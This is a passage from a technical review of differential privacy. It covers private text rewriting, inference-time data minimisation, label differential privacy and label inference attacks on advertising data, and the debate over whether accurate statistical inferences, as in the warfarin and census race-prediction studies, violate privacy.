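DP-Fusion is much better than the earlier private method but only slightly better than deleting the sensitive words. Thareja and colleagues used another language model to compare how much information the rewritings kept, and DP-Fusion's loosest setting beat deletion 56% of the time. They expect a larger advantage in documents where sensitive words are more common, because deletion loses more of the content there.

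The formal guarantee is also weak. The reported ε ranges from 16 to 66, and even at 16 the factor e^ε is about 9 million. ε is this high partly because the accounting adds 6.9 to it however little the text reveals. The evidence that the marked words are safe therefore comes mainly from the failed attacks, and a better attack could succeed.

Words that the tagger misses have no protection. One off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9% of the sensitive items in these cases. Even a perfect tagger wouldn't be enough to hide Ben's depression if his file listed his antidepressants and the hospital had marked only the word "depression". And if the insurer had asked for a report on Ben's mental health, the hospital couldn't have answered without revealing the depression.

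### Asking for fewer details

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, ask people for one sensitive detail at a time and stop once the answer is settled. In their example, a lender calculates

job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

and approves the loan if the result is zero or more. Each detail is a number from −1 to 1, and the lender already knows the applicant's job. An applicant with a job value of 1 gets the loan whatever the other two values are, so the lender needn't ask for them. For an applicant with a job value of −0.9, the result could go either way. If that applicant's location turns out to be 1, the total can't exceed −0.9, and the lender can refuse without asking about income.

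At each step, the program estimates which detail would most reduce uncertainty about the answer and requests it. It can stop when the answer is certain or when the chance that more details would change it is small enough. For linear models like the lender's, it can check exactly whether the answer is certain. For neural networks, it fills in the missing details many times with plausible values and checks whether the answer stays the same.

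With linear models, the method was at least as accurate as using every detail. In one test on banking data with seven sensitive details, most people had to give fewer than two when the program allowed a small chance of error. With neural networks, people gave less than half their sensitive details, and on some datasets only about 10%, with little loss of accuracy.

Data that Ben never hands over can't leak in a later breach, and leaving it out barely reduces accuracy. But the method doesn't limit what the prediction reveals. If the hospital can tell from Ben's age and prescriptions that he is high-risk, the insurer gets the same "high risk" as if he had filled in the whole form. The method often stops early because the details Ben has given make the others predictable, so the insurer may be able to guess them too. The list of questions can also reveal information. In the loan example, anyone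 who sees that the lender approved an applicant without asking for more can tell that the applicant has a high job value.

### Giving the answer only to the person

Showing each prediction only to the person it describes can work well in recommendation services. Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, built a film recommender that uses one list of numbers to describe each film and another to describe each user's taste. The service learns the film lists from everyone's ratings and adds noise to them so that they can be public. It calculates each user's list from that user's own ratings without adding noise. By the billboard lemma, this satisfies joint differential privacy, and the guarantee covers all of a person's ratings together.

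On a standard set of 10 million film ratings, the method matched the error of the best earlier private method while using only 23% of the users. With all the users, its error was at least 7% lower. On a set of 20 million ratings, Chien and colleagues found that the method at a modest ε was competitive even with its non-private version. No earlier private method of this kind had come as close.

The service in this design still holds everyone's ratings. *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines* (Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié, 2012) studies the case where users don't trust the service either. Users randomise what they report, and the service learns only which films belong together. It publishes these groups, and users work out their own recommendations on their own devices. This requires many more users. With 10,000 films and ten ratings per user, it needs on the order of 10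 million users, ignoring constant factors. If each user had rated a fixed share of all the films, it would need on the order of 92,000 at ε = 1.

The hospital could do something similar for Ben without more patients, because it can publish the privately trained model it already has. His phone could then calculate the score, and neither the hospital nor the insurer would see his details or the result. Ben would get a fully accurate answer, and the patients would keep their ε = 1 guarantee. However, the hospital would no longer have scores to sell, and the insurer could still refuse to cover Ben until he shared his score.

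## Releasing labels under label differential privacy

Some recipients want to train their own model and lack only the outcomes to train it on, unlike an insurer that buys scores because it has no model. Suppose a pharmacy chain advertises glucose monitors on news sites. The advertising firm that places the ads knows which page Ana was reading and which ad she saw, and it has its own profile of her. But only the pharmacy knows whether she clicked through to its shop. The firm wants this information for everyone who saw the ad so that it can train a model to predict clicks.

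A model learns to predict an outcome, called the label, from details called features. Label differential privacy protects only the label.

### What the definition covers

Label differential privacy uses the ordinary (ε, δ) inequality but counts two datasets as neighbours only if they differ in the label of a single record. If that record is Ana's, her features are the same in both datasets and only the entry for her click changes. The label can also be a number, such as the amount she spent, and *RPWithPrior* (2026) covers this case.

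Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021), in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, give advertising as the main example, because the ad network holds the features and the advertiser holds the labels. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, add two technical reasons for singling out labels. Models memorise labels more readily than other facts, because training directly optimises a model to match them. And a designer can drop a sensitive feature with some loss of accuracy, but can't train a click predictor without data on clicks.

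The pharmacy can meet the definition by randomising each label and sending the firm the noisy list. The firm may then train as many models as it likes, because everything it computes from the list and its own features is post-processing. The pharmacy can instead keep the labels, take part in the training and hand over only the finished model. Both releases might have ε = 1, but the list contains a noisy label for Ana, whereas a firm that gets only the model must work out her label from the model's predictions.

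### One noisy click

For a yes-or-no label, randomised response flips the true answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is about 27% at ε = 1. Suppose 1,000 people see the ad and 3% of them, or 30 people, click on it. The noisy list correctly shows about 22 of the 30 as clicks, but it also shows a click for about 261 of the 970 who did not click. If the list shows a click next to Ana's name, the probability that she really clicked is 22 in 283, or 7.8%. If it shows no click, the probability falls from 3% to 1.1%.

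The firm can still estimate the overall click rate, as in the drug survey. With 1,000 people, the typical error is 30 clicks, as large as the true count. With a million people, the typical error is about 960 clicks, while the true count is 30,000.

Like Ben with his noisy answers, the pharmacy has to randomise each click once and reuse the result. If it randomised the same event five separate times and every report showed a click, the firm's suspicion would rise from 3% to 82%.

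The method also has uses outside advertising. Companies train language models on people's preferences between two answers. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) treats each preference as a label and flips it in the same way. At ε = 1, the developer would see the opposite of a person's real preference 27% of the time.

### Training on noisy labels

Randomised response adds more noise when there are more possible labels. With ten labels and ε = 1, it reports the true one only 23% of the time and each of the nine wrong ones 8.5% of the time. At ε = 0.1, it reports the true label 10.9% of the time, barely more than the 10% expected from a random pick. *XMix* (2026) points out that learning from such labels is the same problem as learning from carelessly labelled data, so methods for one can help with the other.

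One remedy is to use what is already known about each record. A method called LP-1ST limits randomised response to the few labels that looked likely beforehand, for instance according to a model trained on other data. Malek and colleagues developed another method, ALIBI, which writes each label as a row of zeros with a single 1, adds noise to every entry and never uses the true label again. During training, it combines the noisy row with the model's current prediction by Bayes' rule, and repeats this as the model improves, with no further loss of privacy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, ALIBI reached 55% accuracy at ε = 3, against 28.7% for an earlier method that used randomised response in two stages. At ε = 8, both methods reached about 74%. The same network trained without privacy protection reached about 79%.

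Malek and colleagues also adapted PATE, which needs unlabeled public records to train its student model. Label differential privacy treats the training records without their labels as public, so they can be used for this. The adapted version, PATE-FM, needed 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation as ALIBI.

### Recovering the labels from a private model

Releasing an accurate model can appear to reveal the labels that label differential privacy is meant to protect. The firm knows the features of everyone in the training data, so it can run the model on them to predict their labels, and most of these predictions match the secret labels.

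In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried this on models trained with ε = 0.1, a very strict privacy setting. The table shows the share of training labels the attack recovered and the model's accuracy on unseen pictures, for MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs.

| Training method at ε = 0.1 | Data | Training labels recovered | Accuracy on new pictures |
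|---|---|---|---|
| LP-1ST with prior knowledge | MNIST | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| LP-1ST with prior knowledge | CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| Plain LP-1ST | MNIST | 20.9% | 20.8% |
| Plain LP-1ST | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% | 15.5% |

The last two columns are nearly identical, so the models did about as well on pictures whose labels they had never been given. This is strong evidence that they hadn't memorised anyone's label. The gap between the plain method and the best variants also shows how much of the success depended on the prior knowledge. These are the best variants for each dataset, and PATE-FM and ALIBI recovered less than a quarter of the labels at this setting.

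Wu and colleagues prove that a smaller ε can't prevent the attack. To illustrate their argument, suppose that everybody who sees the ad on a diabetes forum clicks, nobody who sees it on a football site does, and 25,000 people see it on each. At ε = 0.1, each reported label is right 52.5% of the time. The firm can expect about 13,125 reported clicks from the forum, with a standard deviation of 79, so a majority for "click" is practically certain. A majority for "no click" from the football site is just as certain. A model that learns only these two majorities predicts all 50,000 labels correctly, though changing Ana's label would alter her site's count by at most one.

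With a smaller ε, the same thing happens with more people. So for any ε above zero, no limit below 100% on the share of labels recovered can hold for every dataset. An attacker who already knows the pattern gets every label right without seeing any release.

Classifying digits and photographs makes the problem look worse than it is, since anyone who sees a picture of a 7 knows its label. Malek and colleagues distinguish such tasks from predicting uncertain outcomes, where two people with the same features may act differently. Label privacy is mainly useful for uncertain outcomes, because the features don't fully reveal the label.

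### Measuring only what the labels add

Wu and colleagues conclude that the share of labels recovered is the wrong measure. They compare an attack with the best guess anyone could make from the features without using the training labels, and call the difference its advantage. If the best such guess is right 90% of the time and the attack 92%, the advantage is 2 percentage points. Label differential privacy with δ = 0 limits it to

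1 − 2/(1 + e^ε).

This is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2.

To see why, imagine that the pharmacy overwrites Ana's label with "no click" before the release. The firm's guess about her then can't depend on what she did, so it does no better than the best guess from her features. The real data differ from this version in at most Ana's label, so under the definition the probability of any event, including a correct guess, can differ between the two releases by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the same expression. Randomised response reaches this limit. At ε = 1, it reports a click 73% of the time if Ana clicked and 27% if she didn't, a gap of 46 points.

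Applied to the MNIST result, the limit means that at least 91.2 of the 96.2 percentage points were available from the pictures alone.

The proof assumes that Ana's label is independent of everyone else's data once her own features are known. This assumption can fail when the data include members of the same family or repeated ads shown to one person. If Ana responds the same way to five ads for glucose monitors, her five labels reflect one habit. The firm can then learn nearly as much from five noisy reports at ε = 1 as from five reports of a single click, each with fresh noise, so the pharmacy should protect all of a person's labels together.

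### What happened on advertising data

Wu and colleagues repeated the attack on a million records from click logs published by Criteo, an advertising company. At ε = 2, the attack inferred about 97% of the training labels correctly by predicting "no click" for nearly everyone. About 97% of people hadn't clicked, so an attacker could do this without a model.

They therefore gave a correctly guessed click about 32 times the weight of a correctly guessed non-click. Predicting "no click" for everyone then scores 50%, and they estimate that the best guess without the training labels scores 67.6%. The attack scored slightly more than that at ε = 8 but less at ε = 2 and below, where a firm that wanted to know who had clicked would have done better to ignore the private model. The models at those settings were also useless for predicting clicks, which makes the result less reassuring.

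Kalemaj and colleagues at Meta later measured leakage on the same kind of data with a different test. After training, an auditor tosses a coin for each record to decide whether to show the attacker the real label or a substitute. A separate model draws the substitute from the labels that the features make plausible. The attacker guesses which one it was shown, and may skip records where the trained model gives little help. Without the trained model, the attacker would be right half the time on any record, so knowledge of the features doesn't count as leakage. The auditor then converts the attacker's success rate into the smallest ε consistent with it.

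The table combines both sets of results for randomised response followed by a correction for the noise. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. Predicting the average click rate for everyone gives a log loss of 0.135.

| Promised ε | Log loss (Wu and colleagues) | Measured ε (Kalemaj and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.123 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 0.123 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.126 | 1.04 |
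| 2 | 0.151 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.646 | 0.06 |

The model is useful only at ε = 4 or more, where the measured leakage is only slightly lower than with no privacy. When ε is low enough to halve the leakage, the model predicts worse than a constant. The other methods tested also had this trade-off, though better training methods might improve it. The measured leakage is a lower bound, so a stronger attack might find a bigger difference between ε = 8 and no privacy.

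Kalemaj and colleagues also ran their test on randomised response, using artificial data. For promised values of ε from 1 to 4, the test measured close to the full value. Someone who receives the noisy labels can therefore learn nearly as much as the guarantee permits, while the models trained on Criteo's clicks leaked much less under this attack. If the advertising firm needs only a model, the pharmacy has good reason not to send the list.

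If the invented labels look implausible, the attacker can spot them without using the trained model, and the audit's leakage estimate will be too high.

### Noisy labels compared with plain totals

Advertising systems have often released totals instead of adding noise. The pharmacy could randomly divide people into groups of eight and tell the firm how many in each group clicked. The firm would know who is in each group, but not which of them clicked.

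*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) compares such totals with randomised response using two measures. The additive gain is the increase in the share of labels an attacker guesses correctly, much like Wu and colleagues' advantage. The multiplicative gain is the change in the log odds for one person's label, so ε limits it directly.

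For randomised response, they derive an exact formula for the additive gain. If the features put the probability of a click at p, and the flipping probability is π, the gain is

min(p, 1 − p) − π,

or zero if this is negative. At ε = 1, π is 0.27, so for someone with a 3% chance of clicking the gain is exactly zero. Even after a reported click, "no click" is still the better guess, at 92.2%. On one of their datasets, the average gain at ε = 1 was only 0.00095, compared with the general limit of 0.46. The formula gives at most 0.23 at this setting, for people whose label is an even bet, so the general limit is loose for yes-or-no labels.

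Totals do well on the additive measure too, but they can expose labels completely. With a 3% click rate, 78% of groups of eight contain no clicks, and a total of zero reveals all eight labels. To bring the chance of an all-zero group below one in a million, the pharmacy would need groups of about 450. Even then, an all-zero group would change the odds by an infinite factor, and such groups could still occur because a large advertising system may form billions of groups. A firm that controls seven of the eight accounts in a group can also subtract their labels from the total to find Ana's.

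Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models on both kinds of release, using particle-physics data with fairly balanced labels and advertising-click data with highly unbalanced ones. For the same additive gain, the models were about equally accurate. For the same multiplicative gain, randomised response gave the most accurate models, followed by totals with added noise and then plain totals. Plain totals had no clear advantage on either measure, so there is little reason to prefer them for training.

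Their comparison gives exposing a non-click the same weight as exposing a click. In the pharmacy's data, nearly all the exposed groups would reveal only that people ignored an advertisement, which few would mind. The case against plain totals is stronger when both answers are sensitive, such as which of two parties a person voted for.

### People with unusual labels

One person can be severely exposed even when the average gain is tiny. Suppose the pharmacy advertises HIV self-tests and one viewer in 1,000 buys one. It releases the purchases by randomised response at ε = 8. The formula gives an additive gain of less than 0.07 percentage points. But if the list shows a purchase next to Ana's name, the firm's estimate of the probability that she bought a test rises from 0.1% to 75%. At ε = 1, it would rise to 0.27%.

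The same thing can happen with a model. If it memorised the labels of 100 unusual people out of 50,000 and revealed nothing about the rest, the attacker's average success would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. A small ε rules this out because the definition applies to every label, including the most surprising. Average gain is a reasonable way to compare systems, but Ana needs to know how much the odds on her own label can change.

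Malek and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave 1,000 training pictures a wrong label, trained a model and asked an attacker to pick the assigned label from two wrong ones. The pictures themselves were no help, so success meant that the model had memorised the odd label. On CIFAR-100, with both methods at about 70% accuracy, the results were:

| Method | Promised ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
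| ALIBI | 6.3 | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| PATE-FM | 715 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

A measured ε of 3 corresponds to an attacker picking the right label about 95% of the time when it makes a guess. PATE-FM did far better, probably because a strange label reaches only one of the voting models and the others outvote it. However, ε = 715 provides no meaningful guarantee, and Malek and colleagues caution that a better attack could overturn such measurements. The result justifies looking for a tighter proof for PATE-FM, but it is a poor basis for promising privacy to someone who bought an HIV test.

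### Whether the features are really public

Wu and colleagues describe the features in advertising as publicly accessible and not sensitive. That fits a product description, but the firm's profile of Ana may reveal more about her than one click does. Label differential privacy doesn't require any protection for the profile. A file with everyone's full profile and a noisy click beside each name satisfies the definition at ε = 1. This does no harm if the file goes only to the firm that supplied the profiles. If the firm passes the file on, or sells a model that has memorised parts of it, the new recipient may learn things the guarantee doesn't cover.

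Wu and colleagues analyse a recipient who doesn't know the features. On CIFAR-10, this recipient can guess a label with only 10% accuracy. If a release lets them reconstruct the picture, their accuracy can rise above 80% even though the release satisfies label differential privacy. Ordinary differential privacy also protects the picture, and at ε = 0.1 it limits the improvement over the 10% guess to about 5 percentage points. It is therefore the better choice whenever the release might reach people who lack the features.

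Labels can also become features. A recommendation service might protect this week's clicks as labels, then use them next week as part of each user's history. The clicks would then have no protection unless the service used the noisy versions. Being in the dataset can also be revealing. If the pharmacy shows an ad only to people who have searched for HIV symptoms, the list of viewers is sensitive before anybody clicks.

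### What became of the browser interfaces

Much of this research was designed for Google's Attribution Reporting interface, which was built into the Chrome browser and let advertisers learn whether people who saw or clicked an ad later bought something. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) describes how the browser prepared reports on single events or on totals, and released only limited signals with added noise. The interface was meant to make tracking by third-party cookies unnecessary. Those cookies are small files that let one company recognise the same browser on many sites.

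Google then decided to keep third-party cookies. In October 2025, Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, announced the end of Attribution Reporting and most of the related tools, citing low adoption. Lin (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, reported that a few widely used advertising scripts still called the Attribution Reporting interface on about 20% of page loads. The figure was 19.7% the following June, and Lin then proposed replacing the interface with an empty stub in Chrome 152. Google's release notes, *Chrome 152* (2026), record the removal of a companion interface and "related Privacy Sandbox APIs" in August, and Google's status page lists Attribution Reporting as removed. Advertising firms can still use cookies in Chrome to connect an ad with a purchase, without any added noise.

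The proposed successor makes a different choice about what to protect. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026) is a draft from the body that sets web standards, with editors from Google, Meta and Mozilla. *Big Bird* (2025) explains the design:

1. When Ana sees an ad on a news site, her browser stores a record of it on her device.
2. When she buys something, the pharmacy's site asks the browser which ads came before the purchase.
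3. The browser checks how much of its privacy budget is left, then returns an encrypted report. If the budget has run out, the report is empty, but the pharmacy can't tell.
4. An aggregation service adds up many people's reports without seeing any single one, adds noise and releases only the totals.

The pharmacy already knows about the purchase, so the budget covers the ads Ana saw on other sites. In label differential privacy, those ads would be among the public features. The design also doesn't release labels for individual events, so a firm can't use it to build a training list like the one randomised response provides.

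For counting, adding noise once to the total is far more accurate than randomising each label. If each person can change the count by at most one, the typical error for a million people at ε = 1 is about 1.4 clicks instead of 960. But adding noise to the total requires trusting the service. The draft splits that trust between two operators, and the reports stay secret as long as one of them is honest.

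The budget applies to one browser profile, one site that asks about purchases and one week. W3C acknowledges that sites that recognise Ana by her email address can pool what they learn, each within its own budget. A further limit covers all sites together, but it has to be many times larger than the limit for one site, or honest sites would soon use it up. In the draft, W3C therefore treats this overall limit as a fallback against coordinated attacks and concedes that it can't give meaningful protection alone. The assumptions behind the stricter limit for each site also fail in practice, partly because advertisers change the ads they show in response to one another's results.

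## Whether an accurate inference is a privacy violation

The insurer can use the hospital's model to infer that Ben is probably diabetic, however small ε is. Researchers disagree about whether this violates his privacy. The argument goes back to 1977, when the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without access to it.

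### An aim no useful release can meet

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that no useful release can meet Dalenius's aim in general. They illustrate the problem with a database that gives the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose exact height is sensitive, and someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can look up the average and work out her height, even if she isn't in the database.

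The proof constructs a similar hint for any useful release. Suppose the hospital publishes the percentage of its patients who have diabetes, rounded to a whole number, and the secret is whether Ana has it. The hint is "Ana has diabetes if the percentage is odd, and doesn't if it is even". The hint is useless to someone who can't guess whether the percentage is odd, but combined with the published figure, it reveals whether Ana has diabetes. The figure works like the key to a coded message. For longer secrets, Dwork and Naor extract a longer key from the many facts that a useful release contains. Noise doesn't prevent this, because a useful release must be roughly right, and error-correcting codes let the attacker recover the key from roughly right answers.

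Such a hint has to come from someone who knows both the data and the secret, and Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived". They conclude that any definition of privacy has to allow for what the recipient already knows.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) object in *Inferential or Differential* that the height example blames the wrong party. They argue that revealing that a person takes HIV tests ten times as often as average harms that person whatever the average is. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't apply to the odd-or-even hint, which means nothing by itself. Their stronger objection is that the theorem's practical importance is unclear. Few attackers hold a coded hint, but many know ordinary facts, such as that Ben smokes, and most of the dispute is about inferences from facts like these.

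### Inferences that don't need the person's data

Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's aim with a comparison between releases made with and without a person's data. Kifer and colleagues apply this comparison by counting an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if including the person's information in the dataset caused it. In their example, a large study of smoking and cancer that ended in 1972 can't have breached the privacy of a chain smoker born in 1990, even if an insurer uses the results to raise that smoker's premium.

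In 2016, Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made the same distinction between "your secrets", which you can keep by withholding your data, and "secrets about you", which others can discover without your data. He doubted that protecting the second kind counts as privacy, though he acknowledged that this was debatable.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, give the test a mathematical form. If we simply compare cases where Ana's record shows diabetes with cases where it doesn't, other people's records may differ too, for instance because diabetes runs in her family. An intervention, written "do", changes her record and leaves all the others alone. With O for the output and Dᵢ for person i's record, ε-differential privacy is equivalent to requiring that

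Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

for every person, every output o, any two values d and d′ of the record, and every population the records might come from. In medicine, the ratio of these two probabilities is known as relative risk.

Part of the disagreement is about what "privacy" means. Kifer and colleagues define privacy as a person's ability to control access to information about themselves, and confidentiality as an organisation's ability to prevent disclosure of the information it has collected. They note that computer scientists often say "privacy" when they mean confidentiality. So someone can accept that the hospital kept its patient file confidential and still hold that the insurer took away some of Ben's control over information about himself.

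Wang and colleagues want a stronger protection, inferential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about a person from other people's records. In their example, an attacker knows that Alice is a woman in a certain postcode and that a hospital database includes her. The attacker asks how many women from that postcode are in the database, and how many of them have HIV. If the answers are 1,000 and 990, Alice almost certainly has HIV. With noise at ε = 0.1 on each answer, the ratio is typically still within 2 percentage points of 99%. With 100 women instead of 1,000, the typical error is about 20 points, so the noise mainly protects small groups.

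Defenders of differential privacy reply that Alice would face the same inference even if she had withheld her record. Wang and colleagues answer that she gave the hospital her data because she trusted it, and that the hospital fully controls what it releases. This is a strong argument, because the hospital can prevent the inference by refusing to answer.

Wang and colleagues' own solution sets a ceiling on the attacker's confidence for each diagnosis, which can be low for HIV and higher for flu. The hospital puts patients into small groups and publishes each group's diagnoses without saying who has which. If Alice's group has one case of cancer and one of HIV, the attacker can be only 50% sure that she has HIV, but still learns that she has one of two serious illnesses. They also show that a suitable grouping exists only if each diagnosis's ceiling is at least as high as its share of the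 whole file. Their standard therefore still lets an attacker learn the general rate and apply it to Alice.

Graham Cormode showed in 2011 that an attacker can go further and build an accurate classifier from differentially private counts. Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients are diabetic, so the odds are 1 to 9. Obesity and being over 60 are each twice as common among diabetics as among other patients, and a certain prescription is three times as common. For someone with all three characteristics, a simple classifier multiplies the odds by these factors to get 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%. If the hospital publishes the three tables of counts with a total ε of 1, each count has a typical error of about 8 patients. About 3,000 diabetic patients are obese, so the noise hardly changes the result. The classifier works equally well on patients and on people like Ben, so it breaches nobody's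 privacy by the causal test.

### Predicting genes from a warfarin dose

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied this kind of inference in medicine. Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can be ten times as high for one patient as for another, partly because of their genes. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. The researchers trained a model on 2,644 patients to predict the right dose from details such as age, weight, other medicines and variants of two genes. They then used the model in reverse to predict the genes:

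1. The attacker knows a patient's actual long-term dose and some or all of their other details, but not the gene variant.
2. The attacker tries every possible combination of the missing details in the model.
3. Each combination gets more weight if its values are common and if the predicted dose is close to the real one.
4. The attacker picks the gene variant with the most total weight.

Always guessing the most common variant of a gene called VKORC1 is correct 36% of the time. The attack was correct up to 58% of the time, only about 5 percentage points less often than a model trained specifically to predict the variant. For the other gene, the attack was no more accurate than guessing the most common variant.

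With a differentially private model at ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only 5 points better than guessing. But the private models were worse at choosing doses. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a 90-day clinical trial that compared starting doses from the private models with the standard fixed dose. In every group, doctors adjusted the dose after blood tests. At ε = 5 and below, the private models generally increased the risk of stroke, bleeding and death, with up to 1.26 times the mortality of the fixed dose. They showed signs of improving on the fixed dose only at ε = 20 or more, where they did little to protect genetic information.

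In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) argue that the original study greatly overstated the privacy risk. They point out that if 98% of construction workers are men, an "attack" that guesses a construction worker is male will be 98% accurate without exposing anyone. A fair baseline is how accurately an attacker can guess about people outside the data. Fredrikson and colleagues had tried their attack on 853 patients outside the training data, and it was only 3 points less accurate than on the patients used for training. About 19 points of the attack's 22-point advantage therefore came from a link between gene and dose that applies to anyone taking warfarin.

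The other 3 points count as a leak under the causal test. The leak is small but real, since it persisted when the researchers split the patients in other ways. At ε = 1 and below, the researchers could no longer detect it for this gene.

This also helps to explain the harm to patients. The gene helps to predict the dose, so anyone with an accurate model and a patient's dose can learn something about the patient's gene. At ε = 1, the noise protected everyone's genes largely by making the model inaccurate. With many more patients or a better training method, a private model might predict doses well at ε = 1, but the attack would work on everyone again. Differential privacy is meant to remove the 3 points, and a good private model would restore most of the 19.

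Whether the 19 points matter depends on who knows the dose. An employer with access to prescription records could learn something about a gene that the patient never disclosed. Francis and Wagner start from the principle that a dataset can't violate the privacy of people who aren't in it and are independent of those who are. Their baseline is right for measuring what contributors risk by taking part, but it doesn't settle whether the employer wrongs the patient, because critics of the causal position reject that principle.

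### Predicting race from a name and address

In April 2021, the US Census Bureau published trial data to show how differential privacy would affect the 2020 census. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki, McCartan and colleagues, 2021) used the data to predict voters' race. Such predictions have a legitimate use. Jessica Hullman explains in a blog post on the paper that plaintiffs in voting-rights cases need evidence that race is correlated with candidate choice.

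The method uses Bayes' rule to combine a person's surname with the block they live on. Suppose Americans with a certain surname are as likely to be Black as white. If a Black American is nine times as likely as a white American to live on a particular block, the probability that a resident with that surname is Black, rather than white, rises from 50% to 90%. The block data comes from the census.

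Kenny and colleagues tested the method on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where voters report their own race. The predictions were as accurate with the protected census data as with the original data. According to *an urgent puzzle* (2021), choosing the most probable race for each voter is correct for 90% of them. Kenny and colleagues accept that such accurate predictions don't necessarily violate differential privacy. But they consider race perhaps the most sensitive item in the census, and argue that the Bureau should take the result into account when it weighs the benefits of noise against the drawbacks.

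Ten specialists, including three of the four inventors of differential privacy, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork et al., 2021) that treating such predictions as a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". They see the result as good news because it shows that the protected data are still useful for statistics. They also argue that the prediction isn't about the individual, since it changes if she moves across the country.

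The two sides disagree about how much differential privacy's guarantee is worth, though neither claims that the guarantee failed. The noise does little to hide a voter's race when her name and address correctly suggest it. It mainly protects people whose race differs from that of nearly all their neighbours, because a prediction based on the general pattern would be wrong for them, and their own census forms could correct it.

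The Census Bureau's case for adopting differential privacy had a similar problem. Its researchers had used the published 2010 tables to reconstruct individual records, and in 2021 the Bureau cited their success at inferring race as proof that the old protections had failed. Francis and Wagner report that Francis later got better results by guessing that everyone belonged to the majority group on their block. In a revised analysis in 2023, the Bureau set aside people in their block's majority. Among the rest, it could infer race with 95% precision for about 900,000 people, or 0.3% of the population. This leak is far smaller than the first figures suggested, but it is still serious for those people.

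### When records depend on one another

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that differential privacy may fail to hide the evidence that a person took part if people's records are related. Both later worked on the 2022 paper that sets out the causal test, so they evidently don't see this as a reason to abandon differential privacy.

Suppose Ana lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either everyone in the household has it or nobody does. A hospital publishes the number of cases at her address with noise at ε = 1. The true answer is 0 or 10, and the noise has a typical size of 1.4, so an insurer can easily tell which it is. Changing Ana's record alone would change the count by one, so the release satisfies differential privacy. But the insurer's odds that she has the disease can change by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

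In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal describe an attack of this kind on data from Gowalla, a social network where people shared their locations. They used information about who was friends with whom to infer a person's location from differentially private answers. They say that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records, and propose adding more noise when records are related.

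McSherry objected in the comments below their post that there is no such assumption. He wrote that the guarantee still holds when records are correlated, and ensures that any disclosure won't result from the person's own participation. Mittal replied that withholding your genetic data may not keep it secret if a close relative's data are in the database, and that users may expect more protection than they get. McSherry agreed about the relative, but asked whether you have the right to suppress a relative's contribution to keep your own genes secret.

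The measurements are less convincing than the general point. Changchang Liu explained in the same discussion that their measure shows some leakage even at ε = 0, because the attacker knows how the records are related. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data, so this leakage comes from what the attacker already knew. The proposed remedy also requires the hospital to know exactly how strongly people's records depend on one another, which is rarely possible.

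Tschantz and colleagues explain why both sides can be right. In their example, Ada and her son Byron take part in a survey about a genetic disease. If someone changes only Ada's record, the probability of any published result changes by a factor of at most e^ε. But if Ada's actual condition were different, Byron's might be too, and both their records would change. The factor could then be as high as e^(2ε), which is 7.4 instead of 2.7 at ε = 1. The guarantee for Ada's record holds however her health and Byron's are related, but applying the same limit to what the insurer can learn about her health requires assuming that their records are independent, or making some other assumption.

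*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) examines how large the difference can be, measured by the largest factor by which an attacker's belief about one person can change. If records are independent, the limit on this factor is the same as for differential privacy. If correlations are weak, or each person's data correlate strongly with only a few others', the limit stays fairly close to that. Otherwise it can be much larger.

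One of their results concerns yes-or-no data with positive correlations, which arise when people catch diseases from one another, inherit them or have friends like themselves. For such data, the common method of adding noise to a total allows as large a change in belief as any differentially private mechanism. The same mathematics describes magnets, in which a small change in conditions can suddenly align the whole system. Raising ε slightly past a critical value can likewise sharply increase what an attacker may infer. A hospital that keeps ε well below 1 for patients might still give a closely connected community much less protection than it expects.

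Ghosh and Kleinberg agree that learning about cancer risk among smokers isn't generally a privacy violation, and say that protection against inference is desirable in some cases but not all. It is hard to draw the line between a pattern among smokers and a pattern in one household. The causal test treats both as statistical inference as long as no single record changes the result much. A hospital that wants to protect families can instead count two datasets as neighbours if they differ in a whole household, but this requires more noise.

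### Measuring what a release teaches about a group

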